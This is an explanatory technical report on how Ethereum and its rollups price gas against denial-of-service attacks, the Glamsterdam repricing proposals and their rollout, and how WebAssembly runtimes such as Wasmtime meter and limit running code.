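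These figures come from a model that uses the rollups' settings in May 2025. Ethereum's target and maximum for blobs have both more than doubled since then, so the costs would be different today. The model generally assumes conditions unfavorable to the attacker.

Validity rollups mostly inherited Ethereum's gas schedule, which developers had revised mainly to reflect the work of nodes that read and write disks, but a prover does different work. Chaliasos and colleagues measured how many processor cycles a proving program needed for each unit of gas. The average for 100 ordinary Ethereum blocks was about 17. Writing to storage needed less than one cycle per gas, the median opcode needed 369, and one built-in function, modular exponentiation, needed almost 3,000. Ordinary blocks have a low average because their users spend so much gas on storage, so a block containing only computation can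 require far more proving work for the same gas.

They then built nine test blocks, each with under 36 million gas, and proved them on a single graphics processor:

| Main operation in the block | Proving time (s) | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary block (average) | 319 | $0.45 |
| Modular exponentiation | 30,575 (estimate) | $43.06 (estimate) |
| Elliptic-curve pairing | 3,966 | $5.58 |
| Signature recovery | 1,729 | $2.43 |
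| SHA-256 hashing | 1,501 | $2.11 |
| Elliptic-curve multiplication | 199 | $0.28 |

The exponentiation block would have taken eight and a half hours to prove, 94 times the normal proving time. This is an extrapolation from the cycle count, since the prover crashed after nearly three hours. Commercial provers spread the work over many processors, so their delays would be shorter, but Chaliasos and colleagues expect the same blocks to be the hardest to prove.

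The estimated financial loss is less certain than the delay. Chaliasos and colleagues subtracted fees of $0.80 from the $43.06 to get a loss of $42.26. But at their stated gas price and exchange rate, 35.5 million gas would bring in about $8.90 in fees. The exponentiation block would still lose about $34, but the other eight would make a profit.

Two rollups already had defenses. ZKsync Era sets gas costs according to proving work, which greatly reduces the problem but can break contracts written for Ethereum's schedule. Polygon zkEVM charges for the actual proving cost afterward. This prevents losses, but users don't know the fee in advance, and an attacker willing to pay can still cause delays. Linea and Scroll used Ethereum's standard schedule and were exposed to both losses and delays, although their per-block limits on certain operations may have restricted the worst cases.

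Chaliasos and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the rollup teams before publishing and received four rewards worth tens of thousands of dollars. Every team adopted at least one of the suggested short- or medium-term measures. The quickest measures are rejecting very large transactions, charging them at a higher rate or filtering out suspicious ones. These work only while a single operator decides which transactions to admit, and they can block honest users or charge them more. A better remedy for the data attack is a separate data price that rises with congestion on the rollup and never falls below Ethereum's blob price. For proving, a rollup can build the cost into its gas schedule or charge a separate fee.

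In the long run, Chaliasos and colleagues favor separate prices for data, computation and proving. They caution that applying Ethereum's base-fee rule to each resource independently isn't enough, because one transaction uses several resources at once and their prices affect one another.

### Typical costs and rising costs

Except for the refund tokens, these cases all involved prices that were tolerable for ordinary use. The average transaction in 2016 took milliseconds, and the average block in 2025 was cheap to prove. But an attacker can choose the least favorable program, so the longest time that a gas budget can buy is

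budget ÷ (gas per second of the slowest program).

At the speeds Perez and Livshits measured, 10 million gas is enough to run ordinary contracts for half a second, or the slowest ones they found for more than 90 seconds. Even an accurate average does not show how long the slowest contracts can run.

If developers set every price for the worst case, honest users would overpay. If a read from disk takes 28 times as long as a read from memory, a price that covers the disk read is 28 times too high for data a node already holds in memory. EIP-2929 reduces this overcharge for repeated reads within a transaction, but it requires more bookkeeping. It can't eliminate the overcharge, because the price doesn't depend on what each node has cached.

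A price that is right when it is set can later become too low. State lookups slowed as the state grew, but their gas cost stayed the same for years at a time. ChainSecurity argued that either clients needed to look up accounts in constant time or the price had to depend on the depth of the tree. With rollups, gas costs stayed the same even though the resource-intensive work moved from nodes to provers.

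Typical use changes as well. For *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, Heimbach and Babel (2026) sampled 3,000 blocks a day throughout 2025 from Ethereum and from Base, a rollup that runs the same kind of contracts. On Ethereum, writing to storage accounted for 34.9 percent of the gas that contracts used. On Base, the largest shares were 29.2 percent for reading storage and 24.3 percent for computation. When Ethereum doubled its gas limit during the year, its mix moved toward Base's. A price schedule fitted to one chain's traffic may therefore be wrong for another chain, or for the same chain a year later.

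*Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) recommends that developers keep checking gas schedules against measurements instead of treating them as constants. Silva and Dietrichs likewise expect that Glamsterdam's price changes will need revision in later upgrades.

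## How gas costs are measured and revised

To revise the gas schedule, Ethereum's developers must convert running times, which differ between machines and clients, into a single gas cost for each operation that every node applies. Silva and colleagues describe the method in EIP-8038, the proposal to reprice state reads and writes in the Glamsterdam upgrade.

### From running time to gas

A single opcode finishes too quickly to time on its own, so the testers build artificial blocks that repeat it many times. They vary the number of repetitions, run each block several times on every client and fit a straight line through the results:

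running time = fixed time + time per repetition × number of repetitions.

The fixed time covers starting and ending the test. The time per repetition still includes helper opcodes, such as those that supply the inputs, so the testers time the helpers separately and subtract that time. They drop an estimate if the slope could easily be due to chance, or if the fitted line explains less than half of the variation in running time, a lenient threshold.

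The conversion is then a multiplication, rounded up to a whole number:

gas = target rate (gas per second) × running time (seconds).

At a target of 100 million gas per second, 1 gas represents 10 nanoseconds. Suppose a client takes 12 milliseconds to run a block with 100,000 repetitions of an operation and 20 milliseconds to run one with 200,000. The extra repetitions took 8 milliseconds, or 80 nanoseconds each. If the helpers account for 20 of those nanoseconds, the operation itself takes 60 and should cost 6 gas. Two other clients might need only 25 and 40 nanoseconds, which convert to 3 and 4 gas after rounding up. The operation should still cost 6 gas because the cost is based on the slowest client. If developers used the average of the three, they would get 5 gas, and the slowest client would fall behind on any block made up mostly of this operation.

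Silva and colleagues allow an exception for a client that is slow for reasons its developers can fix, so someone has to judge whether a slow client can be fixed.

The target rate is also a choice, and a higher rate raises the gas cost of every operation. An operation that takes 60 nanoseconds costs 6 gas at 100 million gas per second, 5 at 75 million and 4 at 60 million. The rate also sets how fast nodes should execute a full block. Developers want much larger blocks after Glamsterdam and have agreed on a gas limit of at least 200 million, according to Beiko's *Soldøgn Interop Recap* (2026). If every price is right at 100 million gas per second, a 200-million-gas block takes at most two seconds to execute.

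Rounding up matters for fast operations. One that takes 11 nanoseconds would cost 2 gas, almost twice what its running time warrants. Silva and Dietrichs list two proposals for finer units of gas. Developers declined both for this upgrade.

State operations need a more elaborate test because their speed depends on how much data the node holds. The testers used a copy of the state as large as the main network's in March 2026, and a test contract with 10 gigabytes of storage, as much as the largest real contract. An older project, described in the Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *gas cost estimator report*, ran each EVM by itself, with storage access either faked or minimized. Such tests compare arithmetic opcodes well but can't measure how long a disk read takes.

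Even careful tests of single operations can miss slow combinations, such as when one operation evicts data that another needs from the cache. Perez and Livshits used a genetic search to look directly for programs with such combinations, so the two methods complement each other.

### Two early studies

Researchers were measuring gas costs well before this procedure existed. In *An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum to Defend Against Under-Priced DoS Attacks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2017) used an emulator to measure what EVM operations consume, and found that the prices set after the 2016 attacks were still wrong. They suspected that any fixed schedule would leave some operation cheap enough to exploit, so they proposed automatically raising an operation's cost when contracts execute it far more often than in the past. In their experiments, this stopped both known and unknown attacks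 and cost ordinary users almost nothing.

The experiments couldn't show how attackers would respond once they knew the rule. An attacker might spread the work over several underpriced operations and keep each one within its normal range. An honest new application that relied heavily on one operation would also look abnormal and pay the penalty. Ethereum's developers have kept a fixed schedule of gas costs and revise it by hand.

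Yang, Murray and colleagues measured time per unit of gas in *Empirically Analyzing Ethereum's Gas Mechanism* (2019), using terabytes of transaction records timed to the nanosecond. They found that gas poorly reflected the time disk access takes and that the gas schedule disadvantaged nodes with modest hardware. Records of real transactions cover only the programs users happened to run, so they can't be used to find the slowest program an attacker could write. The testers now use artificial blocks for this reason. The timings also applied only to the clients and machines of the day.

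### Why computation keeps its old prices

*EIP-7904*, a proposal to reprice computation, changed direction twice. Glen, Glen and Silva (2025) originally proposed mostly cuts, including reductions from 3 gas to 1 for addition, from 5 to 1 for multiplication and from 100 to 5 for a warm storage read. Tests on seven EVM implementations had shown that many operations were overpriced relative to others. Lower gas charges for computation would let more transactions into each block, and because storage charges would stay the same, developers would have more reason to limit their use of storage. They also considered cuts safer than increases, which can break existing contracts, but acknowledged that cutting too far would invite attacks.

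By January 2026 the focus had shifted to raising gas costs. *Compute operations to reprice in EIP-7904* (Silva, 2026) identified operations that should cost more. The accompanying *New gas cost proposal for EIP-7904* (Ethereum Improvement Proposals, 2026) converted running times to gas at 60 million gas per second and used the slowest client's result. The focus on increases follows from the plan to raise the block limit. An attacker could fill a whole block with an underpriced operation, so underpriced operations determine how large a block developers can safely allow, whereas overpriced ones waste room in a block. In June, the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam repricings* (2026) still listed computation among the areas due for new prices.

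Clients then became faster. Glamsterdam adds to each block a list of the accounts and storage slots that its transactions touch. The list lets a client fetch data from disk in parallel and run several transactions at once. According to Silva and Dietrichs, the testers repeated the measurements on clients with these improvements, and every computing operation they examined reached 100 million gas per second at its current gas cost. EIP-7904 is now an informational document that recommends no change.

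The published results in *EVM Compute Repricing* cover 74 operations, all of which run at 100 million gas per second or faster. Requiring a higher rate would gain nothing, because plain ether transfers also run at about 100 million gas per second and limit the chain to that speed. The same analysis found that 67 of 79 estimated prices could be lower. Developers are keeping those prices. As a result, users pay too much gas for arithmetic, but developers avoid the risk of cutting too far and the work of checking more changes for side effects.

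The decision makes the old prices depend on new software. A node whose client or hardware is too old to process transactions in parallel may fall short of the rate that developers assumed. Geth's snapshot, used as a defense against slow lookups, had the same drawback.

### New prices for the state

EIP-8038 separates three operations that the current schedule often combines: finding an item in the database, changing it, and adding a new one. Silva and colleagues price the first two by running time. They calculate the time for a change by timing a read and a change together, then subtracting the time for the read.

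| Charge | Current gas | Planned gas |
|---|---|---|
| Find an account (cold) | 2,600 | 3,000 |
| Find a storage slot (cold) | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Return to either (warm) | 100 | 100 |
| Change an account, such as its balance | 6,700 | 9,000 |
| Change a storage slot | 2,800 | 10,000 |
| Find and write the account of a new contract | 7,000 | 12,000 |

The current figures for changes are approximate because Silva and colleagues had to separate them from combined charges. The largest increase is for changing a storage slot. Changing an existing value, including the cold access, goes from 5,000 gas to 12,100.

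A contract that changes a slot pays the 10,000 gas only once per transaction, however often it rewrites the value. If it restores the original value, the charge is refunded, up to the usual limit. This rule doesn't cover changes to accounts, so a contract that sends ether to the same recipient three times pays 9,000 gas each time.

Silva and colleagues converted these running times into gas at a rate of 75 million per second, below the 100 million used to check computation. One gas therefore covers about 13 nanoseconds of state access but at most 10 of computation, so gas doesn't measure time uniformly even under the revised schedule. A block of 200 million gas spent on state access could take about 2.7 seconds.

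For an ordinary transaction, the changes partly cancel out. Another Glamsterdam proposal divides the flat 21,000 gas charge for a transaction into parts and drops the part for transferring ether when there is no transfer, which leaves 15,000. The counter transaction that uses 26,010 gas today would then use 27,210, because the lower base charge offsets most of the increase for the write.

### Why one number cannot price several resources

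A block has a single gas limit, but its transactions use a node's network connection, processor and disk. When developers raise the limit, they allow transactions to use more of all three, including whichever is already scarce.

Glamsterdam gives nodes more time to execute a block, but not as much extra time to download it. *repricings for glamsterdam* argues that developers can use the additional execution time only if they also adjust prices. Transactions that consist mainly of data are now charged 40 gas per nonzero byte, so a block of 60 million gas can hold about 1.5 megabytes of them. At that price, a block of 200 million gas could hold 5 megabytes. Developers plan to raise the price to 64 gas per byte. The maximum would then be about 3.1 megabytes, roughly double today's, although the gas limit would more than triple.

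This kind of correction works less well for new state. Processor time and bandwidth become available again with the next block, but an account or stored value stays on every full node. Raising the price per byte along with the block limit keeps state growth in check, but each new contract then takes up more of the block. At the price planned for Glamsterdam, a 24-kilobyte contract, the largest now allowed, would use 37.8 million gas. If a single counter tracked all gas, that contract would leave well under half of a 60-million-gas block for other work, even though storing it takes little processor time.

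### A separate meter for new state

*EIP-8037* (Silva, Perez and colleagues, 2025) counts new state separately from execution. Every transaction uses execution gas to run, and one that adds to the state also uses state gas for the bytes it adds. The sender pays for the sum at one gas price, but the protocol totals the two kinds of gas separately for each block. Only the larger total determines whether the block is full and how the base fee changes.

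Suppose a block with a limit of 200 million gas contains 120 million execution gas and 90 million state gas. A single counter would total 210 million, and the block would be invalid. With two counters, the block counts as 120 million. This is 20 million above the target of 100 million, so the base fee rises by 2.5 percent.

If a transaction fails or empties a slot it has just filled, the protocol refunds the state gas and subtracts it from the block's total, because no new data remains. The execution gas still counts because nodes did that work.

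The price comes from a limit on growth instead of a running time. The aim is for the state to grow by 120 gibibytes (GiB, about 1.07 billion bytes each) a year at a block limit of 150 million gas. Ethereum produces 2,628,000 blocks a year. The base fee pushes use toward half the limit, so Silva and colleagues assume 75 million state gas per block:

75,000,000 × 2,628,000 ÷ (120 × 2³⁰ bytes) ≈ 1,530 gas per byte.

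A new storage slot counts as 64 bytes and a new account as 120. At present, the price of a byte depends on how someone creates it, from about 200 gas in a large contract to 313 in a storage slot. Under the proposal every method costs the same per byte:

| What a transaction adds | Current gas | Planned state gas |
|---|---|---|
| Storage slot | 20,000 | 97,920 |
| Account | 25,000 | 183,600 |
| Contract of 24 kilobytes | 4,947,200 | 37,784,880 |

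If the counter contract stored its result in an empty slot, the transaction would cost 127,131 gas instead of 45,211. Deploying a contract larger than about 7.5 kilobytes would exceed the cap of 16.8 million gas per transaction, so developers will apply that cap only to execution gas.

The case for such steep increases is based on the recent growth of state. After the block limit rose from 30 to 60 million gas, the new state created each day grew from about 105 to 326 mebibytes, or 116 GiB a year. Scaling this proportionally, Silva and colleagues project growth of 387 GiB a year at a limit of 200 million. A Geth node held about 390 GiB of state in January 2026, and performance starts to suffer at around 650 GiB. At the projected rate, nodes would reach that size in about eight months.

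That forecast is rough. Daily growth tripled when the limit only doubled, which Silva and colleagues attribute to a one-time shift in how people use Ethereum. If so, the next increase in the limit might add more or less growth than they expect. The byte counts also leave out the intermediate nodes of the tree that holds the state, so the state will grow by more than the bytes charged for.

The new price slows state growth but doesn't stop it. At a fixed price, the permitted growth rises with the block limit, reaching 160 GiB a year at 200 million gas and 240 GiB at 300 million. These figures, which Silva and colleagues call worst cases, are long-run averages that assume the base fee holds state gas to half the limit, so growth could be faster for a while. At 160 GiB a year, a node that starts with 390 GiB of state reaches 650 GiB in about 20 months. Unless clients are improved to handle a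 larger state, a higher price for adding state can only postpone the problem.

Two meters also make it harder to assemble a block. With one gas total, a builder can simply favor the transactions that pay the most per unit of gas, but with two, the best selection depends on which total will fill up first, and specialists with better software may earn more than ordinary validators. Silva and colleagues concede that this could concentrate block building in fewer hands, but argue that simply adding transactions until one of the totals is full works well enough in most cases. This is plausible while one resource is clearly scarcer, but they offer no measurements of how much a specialist would gain. EtherWorld's *Highlights from the All Core Developers Execution (ACDE) Call #235* records that client developers were also worried about complexity and expected the proposal to come back simplified.

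Fixing the rate between the two resources is also open to objection. Both use the same gas price, and a byte always costs 1,530 gas, so if demand for computation pushes up the base fee, creating state becomes more expensive too, even when the block has plenty of state gas to spare. A market could correct this only if state had its own price, as blobs do. Silva and colleagues reply that developers can recalculate the rate in a later upgrade if a higher block limit changes the expected growth. They based the rate on a limit of 150 million, a compromise between today's 60 million and the 300 million they expect, because using 300 million would have raised prices even more sharply at once. They accept that the rate will be somewhat wrong most of the time. For Glamsterdam, developers declined a more general design that accounts for each EVM resource separately.

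### What a price change breaks

Most contracts can't be edited after deployment, and some have gas amounts written into them. For example, one contract might call another with a fixed allowance of 20,000 gas to change two stored values. These changes use 10,000 gas today but would use 24,200 under EIP-8038. The call would then fail no matter how much gas the sender supplied, because the first contract passes on only 20,000.

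Researchers replayed past transactions from Ethereum's main network under the new gas prices to find those that would behave differently. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (August 2026) sorted the results into four groups. The large majority of transactions ran exactly as before. Some succeeded but used a different amount of gas, some ran out of gas but would succeed with a higher limit, and a few failed even with a much higher limit. Contracts in the last group typically had fixed gas amounts or logic that depended on how much gas remained. The Foundation contacted the teams most affected and set up a page where anyone can look up a contract.

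Replaying past transactions under new rules reveals only the failures those transactions would have run into. It misses contracts that the rules would break but that nobody used in the period studied, and new attacks designed around the rules.

EIP-8037 can break contracts that measure their own gas use. Such a contract may record its remaining gas before and after a step and subtract, which works only if the amount never goes up. Under EIP-8037 it can go up, because a contract that fills an empty storage slot and clears it later in the same transaction can get back nearly 98,000 gas. The calculated use is then negative, and depending on how the programmer wrote the subtraction, the contract either fails or treats the result as an enormous positive number. Silva and colleagues warn that contracts already deployed with this kind of measurement can't be fixed.

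Higher gas costs can also cause transactions signed long ago with a fixed gas limit to fail. Developers use a few of these transactions to install the same standard contracts at the same address on every network. One has a limit of 100,000 gas, which would no longer be enough. The contracts already installed on the main network are safe, but new networks will need new transactions or must include the contracts from the start.

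The Glamsterdam upgrade went live on Sepolia, an Ethereum public test network, on October 6, 2026. Developers planned to launch it on a second test network, Hoodi, on October 26, but called this off four days beforehand. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) explained on November 6 that the security firm ChainSecurity had found several projects that would become vulnerable because they relied on gas rules that EIP-8037 and EIP-8038 change. Developers decided to keep the upgrade off Hoodi until they had resolved the issues.

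Estimates of the damage vary widely. CoinLab's *Glamsterdam could affect up to 15,000 Ethereum contracts* (2026) cited one developer's upper estimate of 10,000 to 15,000 contracts. Chowdhary reported that the security reviews found roughly 200 issues, none critical. The two figures may be compatible, since many contracts are copies of the same code and one issue can affect them all. Neither figure measures how much money the contracts hold, which matters more to their users.

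On November 26 core developers decided to go ahead without changing the protocol, and the execution client teams agreed to ship EIP-8037 as it stood. Owners of affected contracts will therefore have to adapt. They can often raise a gas limit in their website or wallet software, but that won't work if the gas amount is fixed in a contract they can't replace. Postponing the new prices would also have had a drawback, because the Foundation regards them as a condition for raising the block limit safely.

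As of early December, the upgrade is set to reach Hoodi on December 15, 2026, at 19:12 UTC, when that network's gas limit will also rise to 200 million. Developers haven't chosen a date for the main network.

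## How WebAssembly runtimes limit running code

An EVM interpreter executes one opcode at a time, so it can deduct gas before each step. Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime, compiles a program to machine code before running it. With no interpreter to count steps, the compiler has to add the metering to the machine code. Wasmtime can meter with fuel, which counts instructions, or epochs, which limit time, and both slow the program down.

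### Counting instructions with fuel

If the operator turns fuel on, Wasmtime's compiler adds code that tracks how much fuel a program uses. The operator then adds fuel to the store, the object that holds a running program and its data. A store starts with no fuel, so the program stops at once if the operator adds none. According to Wasmtime's documentation, most instructions consume 1 unit. A few, such as the one that marks the start of a loop, consume none because the instructions around them already account for the work.

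The compiler adds up the fuel needed for each stretch of code that runs straight through, and the program deducts the total at once instead of instruction by instruction. The program checks whether its fuel has run out when it enters a function and on each pass through a loop, which is enough to catch endless loops and endless chains of function calls.

Suppose a function counts down from n to zero. Each turn of its loop has five instructions that consume fuel:

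| Instruction | Fuel |
|---|---|
| Read the counter | 1 |
| Supply the number −1 | 1 |
| Add | 1 |
| Store the result and keep a copy | 1 |
| Go back to the start unless the copy is zero | 1 |

Entering the function uses one more unit, the same amount Wasmtime's tests specify for an empty function. Counting down from 1,000 therefore uses 5,001 units, leaving 4,999 if the store starts with 10,000. Counting down from 3,000 would take 15,001 units, more than the store holds. The function has used 9,996 units after 1,999 turns and may continue. After 2,000 turns it has used 10,001, one over the limit, and the next check stops it.

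When a program runs out of fuel, it traps, meaning it ends and cannot resume. The operator can also have the program pause at intervals, such as every 1,000 units of fuel, so that the host can do other work before continuing it. Unlike Ethereum, Wasmtime does not undo what a program did before a trap, so a half-written file would remain.

Wasmtime's documentation warns that the recorded fuel consumption may be inaccurate when a program traps for a reason other than running out of fuel, such as an invalid memory access, although the limit still holds. The developers accepted this inaccuracy to make counting faster.

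### Interrupting by the clock

Chris Fallin, a Wasmtime developer, introduced the second method in *Add epoch-based interruption for coop* (cfallin, 2022). The runtime keeps a shared counter, the epoch, which the host advances at regular intervals, such as once per millisecond. Each store has a deadline, set as an epoch value. The compiled program compares the current epoch with that deadline whenever it enters a function or repeats a loop. Once the epoch reaches the deadline, the program traps, pauses or calls an operator-supplied function that can extend the deadline.

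If the deadline is 10 ticks away and a tick lasts a millisecond, the program gets between 9 and 10 milliseconds, depending on when it starts within the current tick. How much it does in that time depends on the machine and on what else is running. Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* notes that the same program with the same input may stop at different places on different runs, or finish on some of them. With fuel, it always stops at the same place unless something else about the program varies, such as the data it receives from outside.

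Epochs slow a program less than fuel does because the program only reads a number that rarely changes, whereas fuel makes it update a number constantly. *Interrupting Wasm Execution* reports a slowdown of around 10 percent from epochs. The slowdown varies with the program. In a discussion with fitzgen, a fellow contributor to the project, posborne reported speed gains of about 2 to 15 percent from turning epochs off. Fuel slowed a set of small benchmarks by 24 to 34 percent, according to a developer with the username pepyakin. Wasmtime's documentation mentions measurements in which programs ran up to two or three times as fast with epochs as with fuel. Fallin also compared the size of the compiled code for SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, which was 54 megabytes with neither method, 62 with epochs and 68 with fuel.

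Wasmtime's developers are working on an interruption method that slows programs less. The program reads from a particular page of memory and ignores the result, instead of comparing two numbers as in ordinary epoch checks. To interrupt the program, the host makes that page inaccessible. The next read fails, and Wasmtime catches the failure and pauses the program. erikrose, who proposed the change in 2026, reported that these reads slowed SpiderMonkey by 2.8 percent, compared with 14.4 percent for epoch checks. The 2.8 percent excludes the time taken by the interruptions themselves. In a test that included them, throughput was 12 percent higher than with epochs. The feature was still unfinished in November 2026.

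### Who needs a repeatable count

Blockchain nodes must all stop a program at the same point, so they need fuel rather than epochs. Fuel works for them only if all nodes charge the same amounts, and Wasmtime doesn't guarantee that from one version to the next. *Test/adjust fuel consumption in bulk* (alexcrichton, 2026) changed the charges for some instructions, and Fallin approved the change, remarking that the project had never guaranteed what one unit of fuel means. A blockchain that relies on Wasmtime's fuel must therefore keep all its nodes on compatible versions or set the fuel charges itself.

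A cloud host usually runs each request on one machine, and no other machine has to reproduce the result. The host mainly needs to stop runaway requests and let other requests run, so epochs are enough.

Billing is an exception. In the forum thread *Metering options* (spino17, 2024), a user asked which method to use to charge customers for computation. One participant suggested charging by time, as many cloud platforms do. Fallin warned against using epochs for billing, because the counter is imprecise and customers would pay more for the same work whenever other programs slowed the machine down. He recommended fuel for billing by work done.

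The same participant had also proposed counting fuel but using epochs to interrupt the program. Fallin replied that this would be slower than fuel alone. He explained that most of fuel's overhead comes from repeatedly loading the count from memory and storing it again, which happens even if the limit is too high ever to matter, and that epochs would add more checks.

### Checking the count late

pepyakin had a use in mind that required less than fuel provides. He wanted to know whether a program finished within a given number of steps, and would discard all its results if it did not. It didn't matter to him if the program ran a little past the limit before the host noticed.

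He proposed keeping the count in a processor register, which is faster than memory, and removing the checks from the program. A separate thread would interrupt the program 10 to 100 times a second to check the count. At 10 interruptions a second, a program could overrun its limit by up to a tenth of a second. The host would also check the count whenever the program called a host function or returned from one.

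These extra checks keep a program's effects outside the sandbox deterministic. The host checks the limit before the program writes a file or sends a message, so a program that has exceeded its limit can do neither. The exact timing of the interruption affects only the contents of the program's own memory, which the host discards.

In pepyakin's prototype, counting in this way slowed programs by about 5 percent, excluding the interruptions. An earlier version with the count in a register had made one benchmark slower for reasons he did not identify. His measurements also qualify Fallin's point about the source of the slowdown, because the checks accounted for a substantial part of it. Removing them from ordinary fuel, without moving the count to a register, reduced the slowdown from 24–34 percent to 10–25 percent.

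Wasmtime's maintainers were open to the idea, but nobody finished it. When someone asked about it years later, another participant said his team had replaced WebAssembly with its own virtual machine, because it needed properties besides fast metering that were too hard to achieve with WebAssembly.

### Inserting charges into the program

A third method is to rewrite the program before it runs, adding code that deducts from a budget for each stretch of instructions and stops the program when the budget runs out. Wasmer, another runtime, does this with an optional component. The operator supplies a function that sets how much to deduct for each kind of instruction, so the amounts don't depend on the runtime developers' choices.

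fuzing (2025), in *Fine grain control over fuel cons*, gave an example of such a function. It charges 2 units for reading a variable or supplying a number, 4 for an addition and 1 for anything else. Under these weights, each turn of the countdown loop would cost 2 + 2 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10 units instead of 5. fuzing wanted to switch from Wasmer to Wasmtime and asked for the same control there. Wasmtime now lets operators set a cost for each instruction too.

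Instruction weights alone can't price the work of host functions. NEAR, a blockchain whose contracts are WebAssembly programs, has separate charges for them. *ExtCostsConfig*, a page of its specification, lists a base charge for calling any host function, along with base and per-byte charges for particular kinds of work, such as reading the contract's memory or decoding text. A host function that reads n bytes from the contract's memory therefore costs at least

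call charge + read charge + n × charge per byte.

With invented fixed charges of 100 and 50 units, plus 2 units per byte, reading 10 bytes would cost 170 units and reading 10,000 bytes would cost 20,150. If NEAR charged only for the call, both reads would cost the same.

### What an instruction count misses

Even with good weights, a count of the program's instructions leaves out several ways to use up a host's resources.

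A program that calls a host function that sleeps for an hour executes almost no instructions in that time. Neither fuel nor epochs can end the wait, because both work only while WebAssembly code is running. Wasmtime's documentation recommends host functions that hand control back to the host while they wait, so that the host can cancel the whole computation after a timeout. It recommends such a timeout even for programs that pause regularly, since they could otherwise pause and resume forever.

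**Memory.** A program can request a large block of memory with a single instruction and keep it while doing nothing, so Wasmtime lets the operator install a limiter that the runtime checks whenever a program requests more memory. The limiter can cap the size of each memory and the number of memories, tables (lists of references, such as references to functions) and program instances in a store. It applies only to new requests, so the operator has to install it before the program starts.

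The stack, which holds the data of unfinished function calls, has its own limit, 512 kibibytes by default. The limit doesn't apply to host functions, so if one of them uses up its thread's stack, the whole process usually crashes, including any other programs in it.

**Compilation.** Fuel limits a program's execution but not its compilation to machine code. The documentation for Crabbox, a small project that uses fuel to measure test runs, lists compilation and elapsed time in host functions among the things fuel doesn't count. An operator who accepts programs from strangers needs a separate limit on compilation. Wasmtime can save compiled code and load it later, so the operator can compile in a separate process and stop that process if it takes too long.

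A single WebAssembly instruction can copy one byte or many gigabytes. If it always used 1 unit of fuel, it would be mispriced, like the operations attackers found on Ethereum. Wasmtime's *VariableOperatorCost* now lists 16 additional charges for such instructions, based on the number of bytes, list elements or memory pages involved. Wasmi, a WebAssembly interpreter, likewise sets how many bytes a program can copy per unit of fuel.

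This pricing is recent. *Consume fuel in `array.new_default`* (alexcrichton, 2025) added fuel and epoch checks to one instruction that creates large arrays. alexcrichton's May 2026 change completed the work for fuel, with tests that every such instruction stops when the fuel runs out. But an instruction that copies memory still checks the epoch only once, before it starts, so it can run past its deadline. Wasmtime's documentation gives the extreme example of a program that copies 128 gibibytes in one instruction. At 10 gigabytes a second, that would take almost 14 seconds, however short the deadline. The documentation advises hosts that need strict time limits to cap the program's memory, which also caps the size of a copy.

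Stopping an instruction partway can also corrupt a runtime's internal data. RustSec's *Preemption and traps during bulk operations enable breaking internal VM state* (2026) describes a low-severity flaw of this kind, which Wasmtime's developers fixed in versions 46.0.2 and 47.0.3.

### Exhausting the host through its own functions

The work a host does on a program's behalf has caused the most trouble in practice. Most server programs need files, clocks or network connections, which they reach through WASI, a standard set of host functions. In *Exploring and Exploiting the Resource Isolation Attack Surface of WebAssembly Containers*, Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) examined how much damage a program could do through these functions in Wasmtime 24.0.0 and in Wasmer 4.3.2, which offers an extended version of WASI.

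They first analyzed the source code automatically to find out which services of the operating system each host function can reach. They then wrote WebAssembly programs that used these functions heavily, ran them on an isolated machine and measured how much disk and network speed remained for other programs. Three of the results are typical:

| Test | Processor use of the program | Speed before | Speed during the test |
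|---|---|---|---|
| File functions, Wasmtime | 10% | 456 MB/s reading, 238 MB/s writing | 28 MB/s reading, 0.1 MB/s writing |
| File functions, Wasmer | 6% | 456 MB/s reading, 238 MB/s writing | 8 MB/s reading, 4 MB/s writing |
| Network functions, Wasmer | 3% | 875 Mbit/s sending | 62 Mbit/s sending |

The programs did this while using little processor time of their own, so a fuel limit would have been a poor defense. Yu and colleagues did not test the network through Wasmtime, because the version they used did not let programs open connections.

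Yu and colleagues also argue that limits on a process can't fully contain such programs, because the operating system does part of the work outside the process that caused it. In the Wasmtime test, the program used about 10 percent of the processor, while the whole machine used about 25 percent. This evidence is weaker than the disk measurements because they inferred the extra load from a fall in idle time. Linux doesn't count time spent waiting for a disk as idle, so some of the 15-point difference may have been waiting rather than work. They also measured only programs without operating-system limits, so their results don't show how much such limits would have helped. The machine had a mechanical hard disk, and a solid-state drive would probably have handled many small requests better.

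Fuel doesn't count what the host does, which is a more serious problem than the risk of interrupted service. Yu and colleagues consider fuel unsuitable for long-running servers because a server stops when its fuel runs out, but an operator can have the program pause instead, or add fuel before it runs out.

Suggested protections include a file system that limits each program's disk space and number of files, and operating-system limits on processor time, disk access and network traffic. A host can't forbid all the disruptive calls, because legitimate programs also need some of them. It could limit how often a program makes those calls, but someone would have to work out a suitable rate for each application. Counting all the work against the program that caused it might require extensive changes to the operating system's kernel.

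In February 2026, Wasmtime's developers disclosed a related weakness in their own host functions. As GitLab's *CVE-2026-27204* (2026) explains, a program could make the host set aside memory without limit, which could slow the host down or crash it. The program didn't need much memory of its own, because the host was holding data on its behalf. The weakness affected almost every host function that accepts text or lists, and it had a severity score of 6.5 out of 10. No single fix would have been enough, so the developers added four limits:

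| What the host now limits | Default in Wasmtime 42 |
|---|---|
| Resources a program may allocate for itself through the host | 1 million |
| Data a program may copy to the host in one call | 128 MiB |
| Random data the host returns in one call | 64 MiB |
| Headers of a web request or response | 32 KiB |

The developers call the second limit "hostcall fuel", though it counts data, not instructions. It applies to each call separately, so it doesn't limit the total across calls. In March, alexcrichton (2026) proposed extending it to data that programs send one another, which the host also holds temporarily in memory.

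Any of the four limits could break an existing program that exceeds it, so when the developers added the limits to older versions, they set the defaults so high that they would restrict almost nothing. NVD's *CVE-2026-27204 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the repaired versions as 24.0.6, 36.0.6, 40.0.4, 41.0.4 and 42.0.0. An operator who installs one of the older ones has to lower the limits by hand for real protection. Operators who wrote their own host functions must also check whether a program can make them use unlimited memory.

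On the same day, the developers disclosed a second weakness, in the functions for web requests. Lutra Security's *Wasmtime can panic when adding excessive fields to a `wasi:http/types.fields` instance* (2026) describes how a program could crash the host by adding too many headers. The data structure that held the headers had a maximum size, and Wasmtime did not handle the error when a program exceeded it. The same releases fixed both weaknesses.

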